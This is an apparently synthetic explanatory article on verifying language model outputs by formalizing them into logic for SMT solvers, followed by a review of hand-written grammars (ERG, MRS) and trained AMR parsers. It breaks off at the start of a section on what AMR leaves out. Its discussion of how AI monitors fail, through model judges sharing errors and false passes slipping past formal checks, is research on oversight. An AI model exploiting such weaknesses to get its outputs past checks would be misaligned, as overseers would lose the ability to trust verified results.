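# Translating language model outputs into formal meaning representations so that they can be checked

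## The proposal and how a check would work

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Companies now use these models to answer customers, write software and carry out tasks with many steps, and somebody has to make sure that the results follow the relevant rules. One proposal is to use formal logic for part of this checking. A translator turns what the model has written, or what it plans to do, into a meaning representation, which is a formal structure, such as a logical formula, that expresses what a sentence means. The rules are written in the same notation, as a specification. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then works out whether the output fits the rules. Both the translation process and the resulting formula are usually called formalization.

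### More output than people can read

Software development has the best figures on the problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Meta submitted 51% more code changes a month than a year earlier, and that merged changes had about doubled in length. It attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. Meta responded by letting some low-risk changes through without a human reviewer if they pass a series of automatic filters. One filter is a language model that reads the change and must rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for the change to pass.

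Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of model output could overwhelm human oversight long before models write things that experts could not understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. These manual reviews may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

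### Errors that two models share

A second model is the cheap substitute for a human reader, and it helps only where it fails differently from the first. Suppose that two models judge the same false claims, and that they wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which both accept a false claim as

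FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. With error rates of 10% and 5% and no correlation, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, although neither model has become less accurate. At a correlation of 0.25, which is what they measured for text answers, the formula gives about 2.1%.

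Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many errors the pairs shared, so choosing a checker from a different developer may not help much.

The same thing happens in grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer correct because they would have given the same answer, and so overrate models weaker than themselves. More capable models may not fix this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors grow more similar as their capability rises.

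### Leaving the last step to a solver

In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ask how one probabilistic system can reliably supervise another without inheriting its faults. They leave the final decision to a solver instead of a language model. The model splits a user's request into small conditions and extracts facts from the record of what an agent did, and the solver combines them. In their example, a traveller wants a trip to Paris on a budget of $800, and the hotel must start on the arrival day if they fly. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The trip meets the budget condition but fails the date condition, so the solver rejects it.

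Amazon offers a similar checker for answers about written policies. The goal of the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI proposal is broader and includes proofs about what an AI system will do in the world.

### One refund, worked through

Under one airline's rule, a ticket is refundable if and only if the customer cancels it within 24 hours of booking or the fare is flexible. A customer with a basic fare cancels 30 hours after booking, and the airline's chatbot wrongly replies that a refund is due. This case is invented, but *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues that describes Amazon's checker, also uses a wrong refund promise as its motivating example.

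Let t stand for the customer's ticket. A predicate is a symbol for a property, so Flexible(t) is true when the ticket has a flexible fare. Hours(t) is the number of hours between booking and cancellation. The connectives, which modify or join statements, are ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), → ("if … then") and ↔ ("if and only if"). The quantifier ∀x means "for every ticket x", so one formula can cover all tickets.

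```
Rule         ∀x ( Refundable(x) ↔ ( Hours(x) ≤ 24 ∨ Flexible(x) ) )
Fare types   ∀x ( Basic(x) → ¬Flexible(x) )
Facts        Basic(t) ∧ Hours(t) = 30
Claim        Refundable(t)
```

The line on fare types is easy to forget because a human reader assumes that a basic fare is not flexible. A solver uses only the formulas it is given, so without that line it would allow a ticket to be both basic and flexible.

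These lines cannot all be true at once. The rule holds for every ticket, so it holds for t. Since Hours(t) is 30, "Hours(t) ≤ 24" is false. Since t is a basic ticket, Flexible(t) is also false. Both halves of the "or" are false, so the "if and only if" makes Refundable(t) false, but the claim makes it true. Logicians call a set of formulas unsatisfiable when no assignment of numbers and truth values makes them all true. Here, it means that the chatbot's answer contradicts the rule.

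An SMT solver, which handles numbers as well as true and false, can do this without help. Its standard input language, SMT-LIB, puts each operator before its arguments. With a single ticket the quantifiers drop out, and the whole problem is short:

```
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const flexible Bool)
(declare-const refundable Bool)
(assert (= refundable (or (<= hours 24.0) flexible)))
(assert (not flexible))
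(assert (= hours 30.0))
(assert refundable)
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsat".

A checker runs two queries for each claim, one to catch contradictions and one to recognize correct answers. The second tests whether the premises entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Nobody can try every situation, so users of solvers add the negation of the conclusion to the premises and have the solver search for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. If the result is "unsat", no countermodel exists and the conclusion follows. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses the same principle to verify mathematical conditions on control systems.

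| Rule and facts with the claim | Rule and facts with the claim's negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | The claim contradicts the rule: fail |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | The rule and facts entail the claim: pass |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | The rule and facts leave the claim open: abstain |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | The rule and facts contradict each other |

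In the bottom row, the premises are contradictory, so they entail every claim. A checker that ran only the query with the negated claim would therefore pass any claim.

Suppose the customer wrote "the next day" instead of "30 hours". We then know only that Hours(t) is between 0 and 48. A refund is due if the customer booked at eleven in the evening and cancelled at eight the next morning, 9 hours later, but not if they booked at eight in the morning and cancelled at eight the following evening, 36 hours later. Both queries come back satisfiable, so the checker can't determine whether a refund is due and should abstain, returning neither a pass nor a fail. The two situations that the solver found can be used to decide what to ask the customer. A careless translator could easily have written "the next day" as Hours(t) = 24, and the refund would have passed the check.

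Errors can also enter through the rule. Imagine that whoever formalized it wrote "and" for "or":

```
∀x ( Refundable(x) ↔ ( Hours(x) ≤ 24 ∧ Flexible(x) ) )
```

A customer with a basic fare cancels after 10 hours, and the chatbot correctly promises a refund. The mistranslated rule also requires the ticket to be flexible, which it is not, so Refundable(t) comes out false and the checker rejects a correct answer. If the chatbot had wrongly refused the refund, the checker would have accepted the refusal. Both errors come from the formula, since the solver applies it correctly each time.

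### What has to be right, and what the proof covers

A pass in this scheme depends on the translation of the output, the statement of the rule, the facts supplied and the solver.

The translation has to be faithful, meaning that the formula has the same truth conditions as an intended reading of the text. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, by Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, defines formalization relative to a criterion of semantic equivalence, a standard for when a text and a formula mean the same thing. In practice, people substitute something they can compute, such as whether the solver's final answer matches a known one, but a wrong formula can also give the right answer. The paper says that a fully formal and automatic test of equivalence "appears impossible even in principle", because the text is informal. Early evidence on the accuracy of translations is discouraging.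 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that translations into formal languages are mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so a check built on them risks false assurance.

Mistakes in the rule can be hard to see even in an example as small as the Paris trip. The user says the hotel must start on the arrival day, but Zhou and colleagues' formula requires only that check-in is no earlier than arrival. A hotel booked from 19 March would satisfy the formula but break the instruction. This gap is probably easy to overlook because the formula does catch the mistake this agent made.

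The check depends on correct facts, such as the figure of 30 hours. If the customer misremembers it as 20 and nobody consults the booking system, the refund passes the check. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by having an ordinary program read structured data such as prices and dates, and using a language model only for facts that need interpretation. They trace most of their system's remaining errors to extracting facts and splitting the request into conditions.

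The solver's "satisfiable" answer deserves more trust than its "unsatisfiable" answer, because "satisfiable" comes with an assignment of values that anyone can plug into the formulas. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect, yet an output passes the check only if the solver answers "unsatisfiable". Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in several solvers, including z3, one of the most widely used. *Once4All* (2025), a tool that tests solvers on generated formulas, found four soundness bugs in z3 and a competing solver, cvc5.

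The remedy is a certificate, a list of small steps ending in a contradiction, which a much simpler program can verify. For the refund, it would amount to the few lines of reasoning given above. Philipp obtained certificates for all 3,726 solver queries in a test set of programs. *Lean-SMT* (2025) rebuilds cvc5's proofs inside Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, though it supports only about 200 of cvc5's 662 or more proof rules. Certificates can therefore make this part of the chain very reliable, but they don't improve the other parts. Philipp's system, for example, protects a specification against later tampering whether or not the specification is correct.

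A false pass is an output that breaks the intended rule and gets approval anyway. If the formulas are right and the solver is right, a false pass cannot happen, so every false pass involves at least one error along the way. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and this is true whether or not they are independent. Hence

P(false pass) ≤ P(translation wrong) + P(rule wrong) + P(facts wrong) + P(solver wrong)

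If the error chances were 3%, 2%, 1% and 0.01%, numbers chosen purely for illustration, the bound on the total would be their sum, 6.01%. A perfect solver would lower it only to 6%, because the proof covers only the inference from formulas to verdict, which already had the smallest error chance. The other three would not change.

The true false-pass rate may be well below this bound, since many errors lead to a wrong rejection or don't change the result. But the bound is on false passes as a share of all outputs, while someone relying on a pass needs to know what share of passes are wrong. If only 30% of outputs pass, a false-pass rate of 6% would mean that one pass in five is wrong. Errors in the rule also repeat, unlike errors in translation. A mistranslated chat affects one customer, but a rule with "and" in place of "or" gives the wrong result for every basic-fare customer who cancels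 early, until somebody notices the mistake.

The bound also holds only if a claim must be entailed to pass. A checker that passes any claim it cannot refute will pass the next-day refund even if every step in the chain works correctly.

### How this differs from asking another model

A language model acting as a judge would read the airline's rule and the chat and give an opinion. It needs no formulas, it already has the background knowledge that basic fares are not flexible, and it would almost certainly be right on a case this simple. The difference shows in harder cases, such as one An and colleagues describe, in which a park has a $50 entrance fee, a low-season reduction, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and prepaid credits that cost less than their face value but cap the discount. A senior visiting in low season has $35.40, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough.

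Without credits the price is $35.75, and the chatbot seems to be right. With $15 of credits, which cost $9, the total falls to about $35.34 and the visitor gets in. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer correct and gave plausible but flawed reasons. The solver returned both situations, one with credits and one without, and classed the answer as possible but not established. Those models date from 2025, and a current one may well get the sum right. Even then, somebody would have to assess the model's explanation, whereas anyone can check the solver's countermodel by adding up the purchase.

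Persuasive writing also doesn't affect the solver's verdict. An agent can write a convincing account of why its hotel booking is fine, but that doesn't change the dates in the formula. This protection depends on extracting the dates correctly, so shared errors are still a problem. If the chatbot and the model that translates its answer both take "the next day" to mean "within 24 hours", the formula will repeat the chatbot's mistake and the solver will confirm it. Even so, the mistake is now in a short formula that a person can read, and a company can review its rules once and use them for thousands of answers.

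The size of the gain in practice is less clear. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges, but they took their correct answers from a majority vote of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge model in their main tests. The figure therefore measures agreement with a panel of the same kind of judge that the method is meant to replace.

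### Where the idea comes from

Attempts to put reasoning into a formal language go back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague applied the tools of modern logic to English, on the principle that a sentence's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Formal semantics, which he shaped, describes a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. Computational linguists built such analyses into hand-written grammars, such as the English Resource Grammar, and into semantic parsers, programs that map sentences to meaning representations. Early parsers turned questions into database queries using hand-written rules. Later ones learned the mapping from annotated examples, first with statistical grammars and then with neural networks. The word "autoformalization" appeared in 2018 for the automatic translation of mathematics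 into the languages of proof assistants. Researchers have since used language models to extend the practice far beyond mathematics, often without using the name. Mensfelt and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found the word in all 32 on mathematics, in 8 of the 30 on logical inference, and in none of the 24 on planning and knowledge representation, although all of them describe much the same task. They regard autoformalization as a special case of semantic parsing in which the target languages have a precise semantics and a means of proof.

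## Hand-written grammars and how much text they cover

A precision grammar is a hand-written grammar that aims to accept only well-formed sentences and to derive a meaning representation for each. The largest is the English Resource Grammar (ERG). Flickinger recalls in *Implementing a theory at scale* (2024) that work on it began at Stanford in 1994, to handle fairly short English sentences in Verbmobil, a speech translation system.

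A hand-written grammar suits automatic checking in that it always gives the same sentence the same analyses, and a linguist can trace each analysis to particular rules and correct any that are faulty. Its usefulness then depends on how often it produces the right analysis for sentences its writers did not anticipate.

### From words to meaning

The ERG consists of a lexicon and a set of rules. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 release has 44,366 lexical entries. Each entry belongs to one of 1,398 types, which determine how a word behaves in a sentence. "Bark" has one entry as a verb and another as a noun. "Law" has an extra entry for when a clause follows it, as in "There is a law that …". A hundred lexical rules produce forms such as plurals, and 298 syntactic rules join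 words into phrases and phrases into sentences.

A separate program, the parser, applies the grammar to a sentence. It looks up every word, then joins neighbours into larger pieces until one piece spans the whole sentence. Each piece has a set of features, such as singular or plural, and the parser can join two pieces only if their features are compatible. "The dogs barks" fails because the subject is plural and the verb needs a singular one. The parser keeps every combination that works, so for "The dog barks" it finds both the sentence about a dog barking and an unlikely noun phrase in which "barks" is the plural of the bark on a tree (Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez, *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing*, 2023).

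The parser builds the meaning at the same time as the structure. Every lexical entry contributes a piece of meaning, and every rule states how to join the pieces. The result is in Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), a notation that Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues set out in *Minimal Recursion Semantics* (2005). An MRS is a flat list of predications, usually one per word, with some constraints on how they fit together. In slightly simplified form, "Every student saw a teacher" comes out as

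```
Top           h0
Predications  h1: every(x, h2, h3)
              h4: student(x)
              h5: see(x, y)
              h6: a(y, h7, h8)
              h9: teacher(y)
Constraints   h0 =q h5    h2 =q h4    h7 =q h9
```

The symbol before each colon is a label that names the predication. The letters x and y stand for individuals, here a student and a teacher. "Every" and "a" are quantifiers, and each has two holes where other predications go. One hole takes the restriction, which specifies what kind of thing the quantifier ranges over, and the other takes the body, which specifies what is true of those things. So every(x, h2, h3) means "for every x such that h2, h3". The ERG's actual output also records details such as tense, and it names the roles. The project's wiki page *ErgSemantics_Basics* lists ARG0, ARG1 and so on for ordinary arguments, and RSTR and BODY for the two holes of a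 quantifier.

To turn this into a formula, a program has to put one label into each hole. Counting the top, there are five holes and five labels, so there are 120 ways to pair them. Most of these produce nonsense, because the pieces must form a single tree, so "every" cannot be inside its own body. Each variable must also be inside the quantifier that introduces it, so see(x, y) must be inside both "every" and "a".

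The constraints written =q remove the remaining mistakes. They require a hole to contain a given label either directly or with nothing but quantifiers in between. Without h2 =q h4, a program could put "see" in the restriction of "every" and "student" in its body. The formula would then state that there is a teacher such that everyone who saw that teacher is a student, which is a different claim. Two pairings satisfy all the conditions:

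```
h0=h1  h2=h4  h3=h6  h7=h9  h8=h5
   every(x, student(x), a(y, teacher(y), see(x, y)))

h0=h6  h7=h9  h8=h1  h2=h4  h3=h5
   a(y, teacher(y), every(x, student(x), see(x, y)))
```

In the notation of the refund example, with ∃y for "there is at least one y", they are

```
∀x ( Student(x) → ∃y ( Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y) ) )
∃y ( Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x ( Student(x) → Saw(x, y) ) )
```

The formula that begins with ∀x means that each student saw a teacher, but not necessarily the same one. The formula that begins with ∃y means that all the students saw the same teacher. If Ana saw Ms Cole, Ben saw Mr Diaz, and nobody saw anyone else, only the ∀x formula is true.

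### Why MRS leaves scope open

Linguists call this a scope ambiguity, because the readings differ in which quantifier contains the other. The words and grammar don't determine which reading is meant, so the MRS leaves the choice open, which is called underspecification. Copestake and colleagues show that even a sentence as short as "Every dog probably chases some white cat" has six readings, because "probably" can also take different positions. A parser that listed them separately would return six analyses when one underspecified analysis is enough. The choice rarely matters for translation between languages.

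The flat list also avoids some needless differences between formulas that mean the same thing. In ordinary logic, "fierce black cat" could be written as fierce and (black and cat) or as (fierce and black) and cat. These are equivalent but look different to a program, and no program can decide in general whether two logical formulas are equivalent. Earlier flat notations dropped scope altogether, so they gave the same representation to "Every white horse is old" and "Every old horse is white". MRS uses labels and holes to keep such sentences distinct.

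A solver needs complete formulas, so a checker must eventually fill the holes, but it can fill them in every permitted way and compare the verdicts. Suppose a school requires each student to see a teacher. "Every student saw a teacher" meets this requirement on both readings, so the ambiguity is harmless. If the school requires the whole class to see the same teacher, only one reading meets the requirement, so the checker should abstain or ask which was meant. If the translator commits to a single formula from the start, the checker can't detect the ambiguity.

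### Four things that a success rate can count

Published success rates for grammars measure different things. For example, a writer might use "We saw a man with a telescope" to mean that we had the telescope, but the sentence can also mean that the man had it.

The loosest count, usually called coverage, includes the sentence if the parser returns any analysis. A stricter count includes it only if we have the telescope in one of the returned analyses. A third includes it only if that analysis is ranked first, which is what matters for a program that uses only the top result. The strictest requires a correct logical formula, with scope resolved as the writer meant it.

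An automatic check depends on how the analyses are ranked and on the formula, but most published figures only count whether some analysis, or some correct analysis, exists. Terminology also varies. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (Zamaraeva, Allegue and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) uses "accuracy" for the share of sentences whose desired analysis is among those the grammar produces, whatever its rank. The release notes in *English Resource Grammar*, from DELPH-IN, the research network that maintains the ERG, report 93.77% "syntactic coverage" for 2023, while Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez give the same number as average accuracy and put coverage at 96.96%.

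Even a correct MRS needs more work before it is a usable formula. Besides the question of scope, its predications follow the words of the sentence, so "you are due a refund" and "you can have your money back" produce different predications. The airline's rule in the refund example uses Refundable(t), so somebody has to map both phrasings to that predicate.

### The record from 2004 to 2025

An early test on unfamiliar text gave poor results. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, drew 20,000 strings at random from the written part of that corpus, a large collection of British texts. The ERG then had about 10,500 lexical items and could handle unknown words only if they were names or numbers. The team therefore set aside every string that contained any other unknown word, which left 32%. The parser returned at least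 one analysis for 57% of those, and for 83% of the parsed strings the set included a correct one. Together,

0.32 × 0.57 × 0.83 ≈ 0.15

so about 3,000 of the 20,000 strings had a correct analysis. Most of the loss came from the small vocabulary, since 68% of the strings never reached the parser.

*Beauty and the Beast*, by Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues, used a sample of 1,190 strings whose words were all known to diagnose why parsing failed. Missing lexical entries caused 41% of the failures and missing constructions 39%. Sentence fragments, mistakes in preparing the text and limits on the parser's resources caused 4% each. Only 8% came from text that a grammar should reject, such as ungrammatical strings.

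Entries could be missing from the lexicon even when every word was known. The lexicon could contain "table" as a noun but not as a verb, or "take" and "off" but not "take off". One sentence that failed to parse was ordinary advice of the sort a chatbot might give. It began "Always exercise gently to begin with" and went on to recommend building up gradually. The team fed simplified versions to the parser until they had found four gaps: "exercise" as a verb without an object, the phrase "to begin with", the verb "build up", and one use of "never". Any one of these gaps was enough to make the parse fail.

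Missing vocabulary is easier to add than missing constructions, because most new words fit an existing type, while a new construction needs an analysis that works with all the others. When the developers added the vocabulary of a 300-item excerpt from tourism brochures, coverage of the excerpt rose above 90%. A company checking answers about its own products could probably make a similar gain by adding its own terms.

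The ERG grew a great deal over the next decade. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) compares release 1214 (2014) with the 2018 release on about 58,000 sentences. A sentence is "verified" if an annotator found the intended analysis among those the grammar produced.

| Text | Average length in tokens | Any parse, 1214 | Verified, 1214 | Verified, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
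| Essay on open-source software | 22 | 92% | 79% | 93% |
| Wikipedia | 18 | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| Brown corpus, mixed genres | 18 | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 21 | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Scheduling and hotel dialogues | 7 | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Norwegian tourism texts | 14 | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| English learner sentences | 12 | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Customer emails | 9 | 97% | 95% | 98% |

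The 1214 release parsed 711 sentences of the essay, but annotators found the intended analysis for only 604, leaving about 15% of the parsed sentences without a correct analysis. For customer emails, the share was under 4%. The true shares may be a little lower, since the annotators saw only the 500 highest-ranked analyses of each sentence. They saw all the analyses for the 2018 release, which accounts for a small part of the improvement.

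These results also come from texts that the developers use to find and fill gaps in coverage, so results on new text are likely to be worse. The British National Corpus test did not have this advantage, though it used a much smaller grammar.

Wider coverage has also made the ERG somewhat less precise. The 1214 release had no general rule for compounds with a plural first noun, such as "weapons production", and instead listed common cases. The 2018 release has such a rule, and 1,055 sentences in the test texts use it, but this release also accepts "flowers garden", which the earlier version rejected.

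Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez report that the 2023 release of the grammar produced some analysis for 96.96% of 105,155 sentences from 30 sets of texts, and a correct one for 93.77%. According to the documentation of the 2025 release, which Zamaraeva and colleagues cite, the grammar will parse 94% of reasonably well-edited English. Given the 2023 figures, this is probably the share of sentences whose analyses include a correct one.

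A rate of 94% per sentence is less comfortable for a whole answer. If an answer has 20 sentences and failures are independent, the chance that all of them get through is

0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

so about 71% of such answers contain at least one sentence that the grammar cannot handle. In practice failures probably cluster, because a text with unusual vocabulary or long sentences has more of them. Clustering leaves more answers free of failures, and the share would be higher than 29%. To get 90% of 20-sentence answers through without clustering, a grammar would need a rate of about 99.5% per sentence.

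### Choosing among the analyses

All of this assumes that somebody picks the right analysis from a large set. In the British National Corpus test, strings of 10 to 20 words had 64 analyses on average. MacKinlay, Dridan and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-Domain Effects on Parse Selection for Precision Grammars*, counted about 260 per sentence for Wikipedia articles and 304 for the essay on open-source software, and these figures are too low because they stopped counting at 500. Most of the analyses are grammatically possible but absurd, and it takes knowledge of the world to see, for example, that a writer is unlikely to mean "barks" as a noun.

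In practice, a statistical model chooses among the analyses. Annotators mark the intended analysis of parsed sentences, and the model learns from their choices which features make an analysis likely. Oepen, Flickinger and Bond (2004), in *Towards Holistic Testing*, call the problem "AI-complete", meaning that a full solution would require general intelligence. In their preliminary results, a model ranked exactly the right analysis first for a little over 80% of sentences. This figure covers only sentences with several analyses, one of which an annotator had marked as right, so it excludes sentences that the grammar could not analyse. Much of the annotated text at the time was also short, with dialogue turns and customer emails averaging about eight words.

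Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often the first-ranked analysis is correct, 0.94 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different decades and different texts. Newer ranking models may well do better than 80%, while longer sentences have more analyses and are harder to rank. If three in four sentences were analyzed correctly and errors were independent, about 24% of five-sentence answers would have the right analysis for every sentence, as would about one in 300 answers of 20 sentences.

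The ranking also depends on the kind of text. MacKinlay and colleagues wondered whether a hand-written grammar, whose rules hold for English in general, would suffer less from a change of subject than a parser learned entirely from examples. They trained ranking models on hiking brochures and on Wikipedia articles and tested each on both. Training on the same kind of text as the test improved exact matches by 10–16%. The grammar's rules may carry over well, but the ranking model still has to learn from examples.

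The remedy takes fairly little work. Adding about 11,000 tokens of annotated text from the new domain, or some 730 sentences of Wikipedia length, raised a score that gives credit for partly correct analyses by 2–3%. Oepen and colleagues mention a student who annotated about 2,000 sentences a week, though those may have been shorter. A gain in partial credit matters less when the parse goes to a solver than in most other applications, because if "within 24 hours" attaches to the wrong verb, the verdict can be wrong even when the rest of the formula is correct.

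### Text written by language models

The ERG's developers built it for human writing, but the proposal would apply it to text written by language models. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the 2025 release on news text from six models: four sizes of LLaMA, one Falcon and one Mistral. Each model had received a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article's opening paragraph, and had written a continuation. The researchers compared how often each construction and type of word occurred in the models' text and in the real articles.

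The models wrote more like one another than the journalists did. They used a less varied mix of constructions, and the journalists used roughly twice as many different lexical entries as any single model. Several rarer constructions were much less common in the machine text. For example, in samples of 25,000 sentences, the journalists joined bare nouns, as in "author and commentator", 311 times, compared with an average of 117 times for the models. The models also wrote shorter sentences and relied more on basic patterns such as a verb with its object.

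This suggests that machine-written text could be easier to parse than human text, because missing words and constructions caused 80% of the diagnosed failures in the British National Corpus test. But the models also used more relative clauses, 6,721 against 4,929, and joined clauses more often. Structures like these tend to increase the number of possible analyses. So the parser might return a correct analysis more often, but that analysis might be harder for the ranking model to pick out.

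The study compares how often constructions occur, so it doesn't show what share of machine-written sentences the ERG analyzes correctly. To find out, annotators would have to check a sample of model output, as they did for the essay and the customer emails. The models were also small by current standards, all from before October 2023, and they wrote only news. An assistant's answer today often contains headings, bulleted fragments and code, which are less like the sentences the ERG was made for than news is.

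### Length, speed and labour

Informal language seems to reduce coverage only a little. Customer emails and spoken dialogues have some of the best results in the table, though they were also the ERG's first applications. Sentence length reduces coverage more. A longer sentence has more chances to include an unknown use of a word, and in the British National Corpus test the share of strings with any analysis fell steadily as they got longer. Policy writers and language models could improve coverage by keeping sentences short.

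Long sentences also take time and memory, because the parser keeps track of every combination that could still lead to a full parse. Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez report that a sentence often takes more than a second, and that some long ones need more memory than an ordinary computer has. They made parsing about three times faster with a supertagger, a small trained model that chooses a type for each word in advance, leaving the parser fewer options to try. Their best supertagger chooses the right type for 96% of words. One wrong type usually ruins the parse of the whole sentence. The test sentences average about 17 words, so if errors were independent, only about half of the sentences would have every word right. They therefore let the parser consider all the options for a list of error-prone words.

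Hand-written grammars take a great deal of human work. The ERG has been in development for more than thirty years, and it has grown from 77 rules for combining words and phrases in 2003 to 298 in 2025. Annotators also have to review the sentences whose analyses change with each release. The ERG is open source, so anyone can now use it without repeating that work, but most other languages have nothing like it. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) presents 23 grammars for 17 languages, and describes those for English, German, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish as mature and broad in coverage.

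The Spanish Resource Grammar is the second largest in this family, with a lexicon of 54,510 lemmas, or dictionary forms. It had been unused for at least ten years when Zamaraeva and colleagues spent a year making it work with current software. They tested it on 2,291 sentences of up to ten words from a Spanish news corpus. The parser returned some analysis for 92% of the sentences and a correct one for 82%. As sentence length increased from three words to ten, the share with any analysis stayed at 91–93%, but the share with a correct one fell from 89% to 76%.

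Even at these lengths, sentences had 482 analyses on average, and a few had millions. The grammar also failed on some very plain sentences. It had no analysis for "Mis amigos pueden venir si quieren" ("My friends can come if they want"), because the entry for "querer" did not allow the verb to share its subject with "can come". A company's rules consist mostly of sentences like this one, which say who may do what and on what condition.

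### When the parser returns nothing

One argument for precision grammars is that their failures are visible. If a sentence lies outside the grammar, the parser returns nothing, and the checker can abstain and refer the sentence to a person. A trained parser or a language model nearly always returns something, so its failures look the same as its successes. Visible failures are an advantage for oversight because an abstention takes up someone's time, while a false pass lets a rule violation go undetected.

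However, it applies only to sentences with no analysis, which are a minority of the failures. By the 2023 figures, about 30 of every 1,000 sentences get no analysis. Another 32 get only wrong ones, and the parser gives no warning. The remaining 938 have a correct analysis in the set, but if the ranking model picks it 80% of the time, 188 of them come out wrong. That makes 220 silent errors and 30 visible ones. Even if the ranking model were right 95% of the time, about 79 silent errors would remain. Many of these would not change a verdict, but nothing marks the ones that would.

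A grammar can also accept sentences that it should reject. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the Spanish grammar on 100 short sentences by learners, 36 of them ungrammatical, and the parser returned an analysis for 61% of the ungrammatical ones. One learner had written "Mis abuelos son personas famosos", with a masculine adjective after a feminine noun, to mean "My grandparents are famous people". The grammar could not attach "famous" to "people", so it attached it to the whole verb phrase, giving roughly "My grandparents are people while being famous". The researchers note that grammars tend to accumulate such errors when their developers put coverage first. DELPH-IN's notes for the 2018 release also list a "robust" parsing mode and "bridging" rules. The bridging rules are off by default, and a checker that relies on visible failures should leave them off, or at least record when it uses them.

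Instead of ranking a grammar's analyses of a sentence, a checker can test all of them. If they all lead to the same verdict, it doesn't matter which one the writer meant, as long as the right analysis is somewhere in the set. In the 2023 figures, the set contains the right analysis for about 97% of the sentences that have any analysis. However, the checker abstains more often, because a single absurd analysis among hundreds can lead to a different verdict. Most differences between analyses wouldn't affect a check on whether an answer mentions a refund. If the check is on which customers qualify for one, a single analysis that attaches "within 24 hours" to the wrong phrase is enough to force an abstention.

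## Trained semantic parsers and where they break

The alternative to writing a grammar is to train a parser on examples. Annotators write meaning representations for thousands of sentences, and a neural network learns to reproduce them. Nobody has to add missing verbs or constructions by hand. The resulting parser returns an analysis for almost any input, so the main concern is accuracy rather than coverage.

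### Learning to write a graph

The most widely studied target for such parsers is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which dates from 2013. An AMR is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations between them. For the invented sentence "The airline did not contact the customer who cancelled the ticket", the graph is

```
(c / contact-01
   :polarity -
   :ARG0 (a / airline)
   :ARG1 (p / customer
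      :ARG0-of (k / cancel-01
         :ARG1 (t / ticket))))
```

The letter before each slash names a node, and the word after it is the node's concept. The number in "contact-01" identifies the verb's sense in a dictionary called PropBank. ARG0 is roughly whoever acts, and ARG1 is the person or thing the action affects. The line ":polarity -" negates "contact". "ARG0-of" is the ARG0 relation read backwards, so the customer is the one who cancelled.

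Because this notation is plain text, a language model can learn to write it much as it would learn to translate into French. Li and Fowlie (2025), in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, give the size of the standard collection, AMR 3.0, as 55,635 training sentences and 1,898 test sentences. Developers usually fine-tune an existing model on these, which means that they continue its training on the new task. The model then writes the graph one token, or piece of text, at a time. If x is the sentence and o₁ to oₙ are the tokens of the graph, the probability of the whole output is

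P(o | x) = P(o₁ | x) · P(o₂ | x, o₁) · … · P(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

and the program looks for an output that makes this high. Some output always scores best, even if the input is a fragment, contains a typing error or uses a construction that the model has never met. A grammar can run out of applicable rules, but a trained parser only ranks better and worse answers. It fails visibly only when the text it writes is not a valid graph, for instance because a bracket is missing.

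### What AMR leaves out

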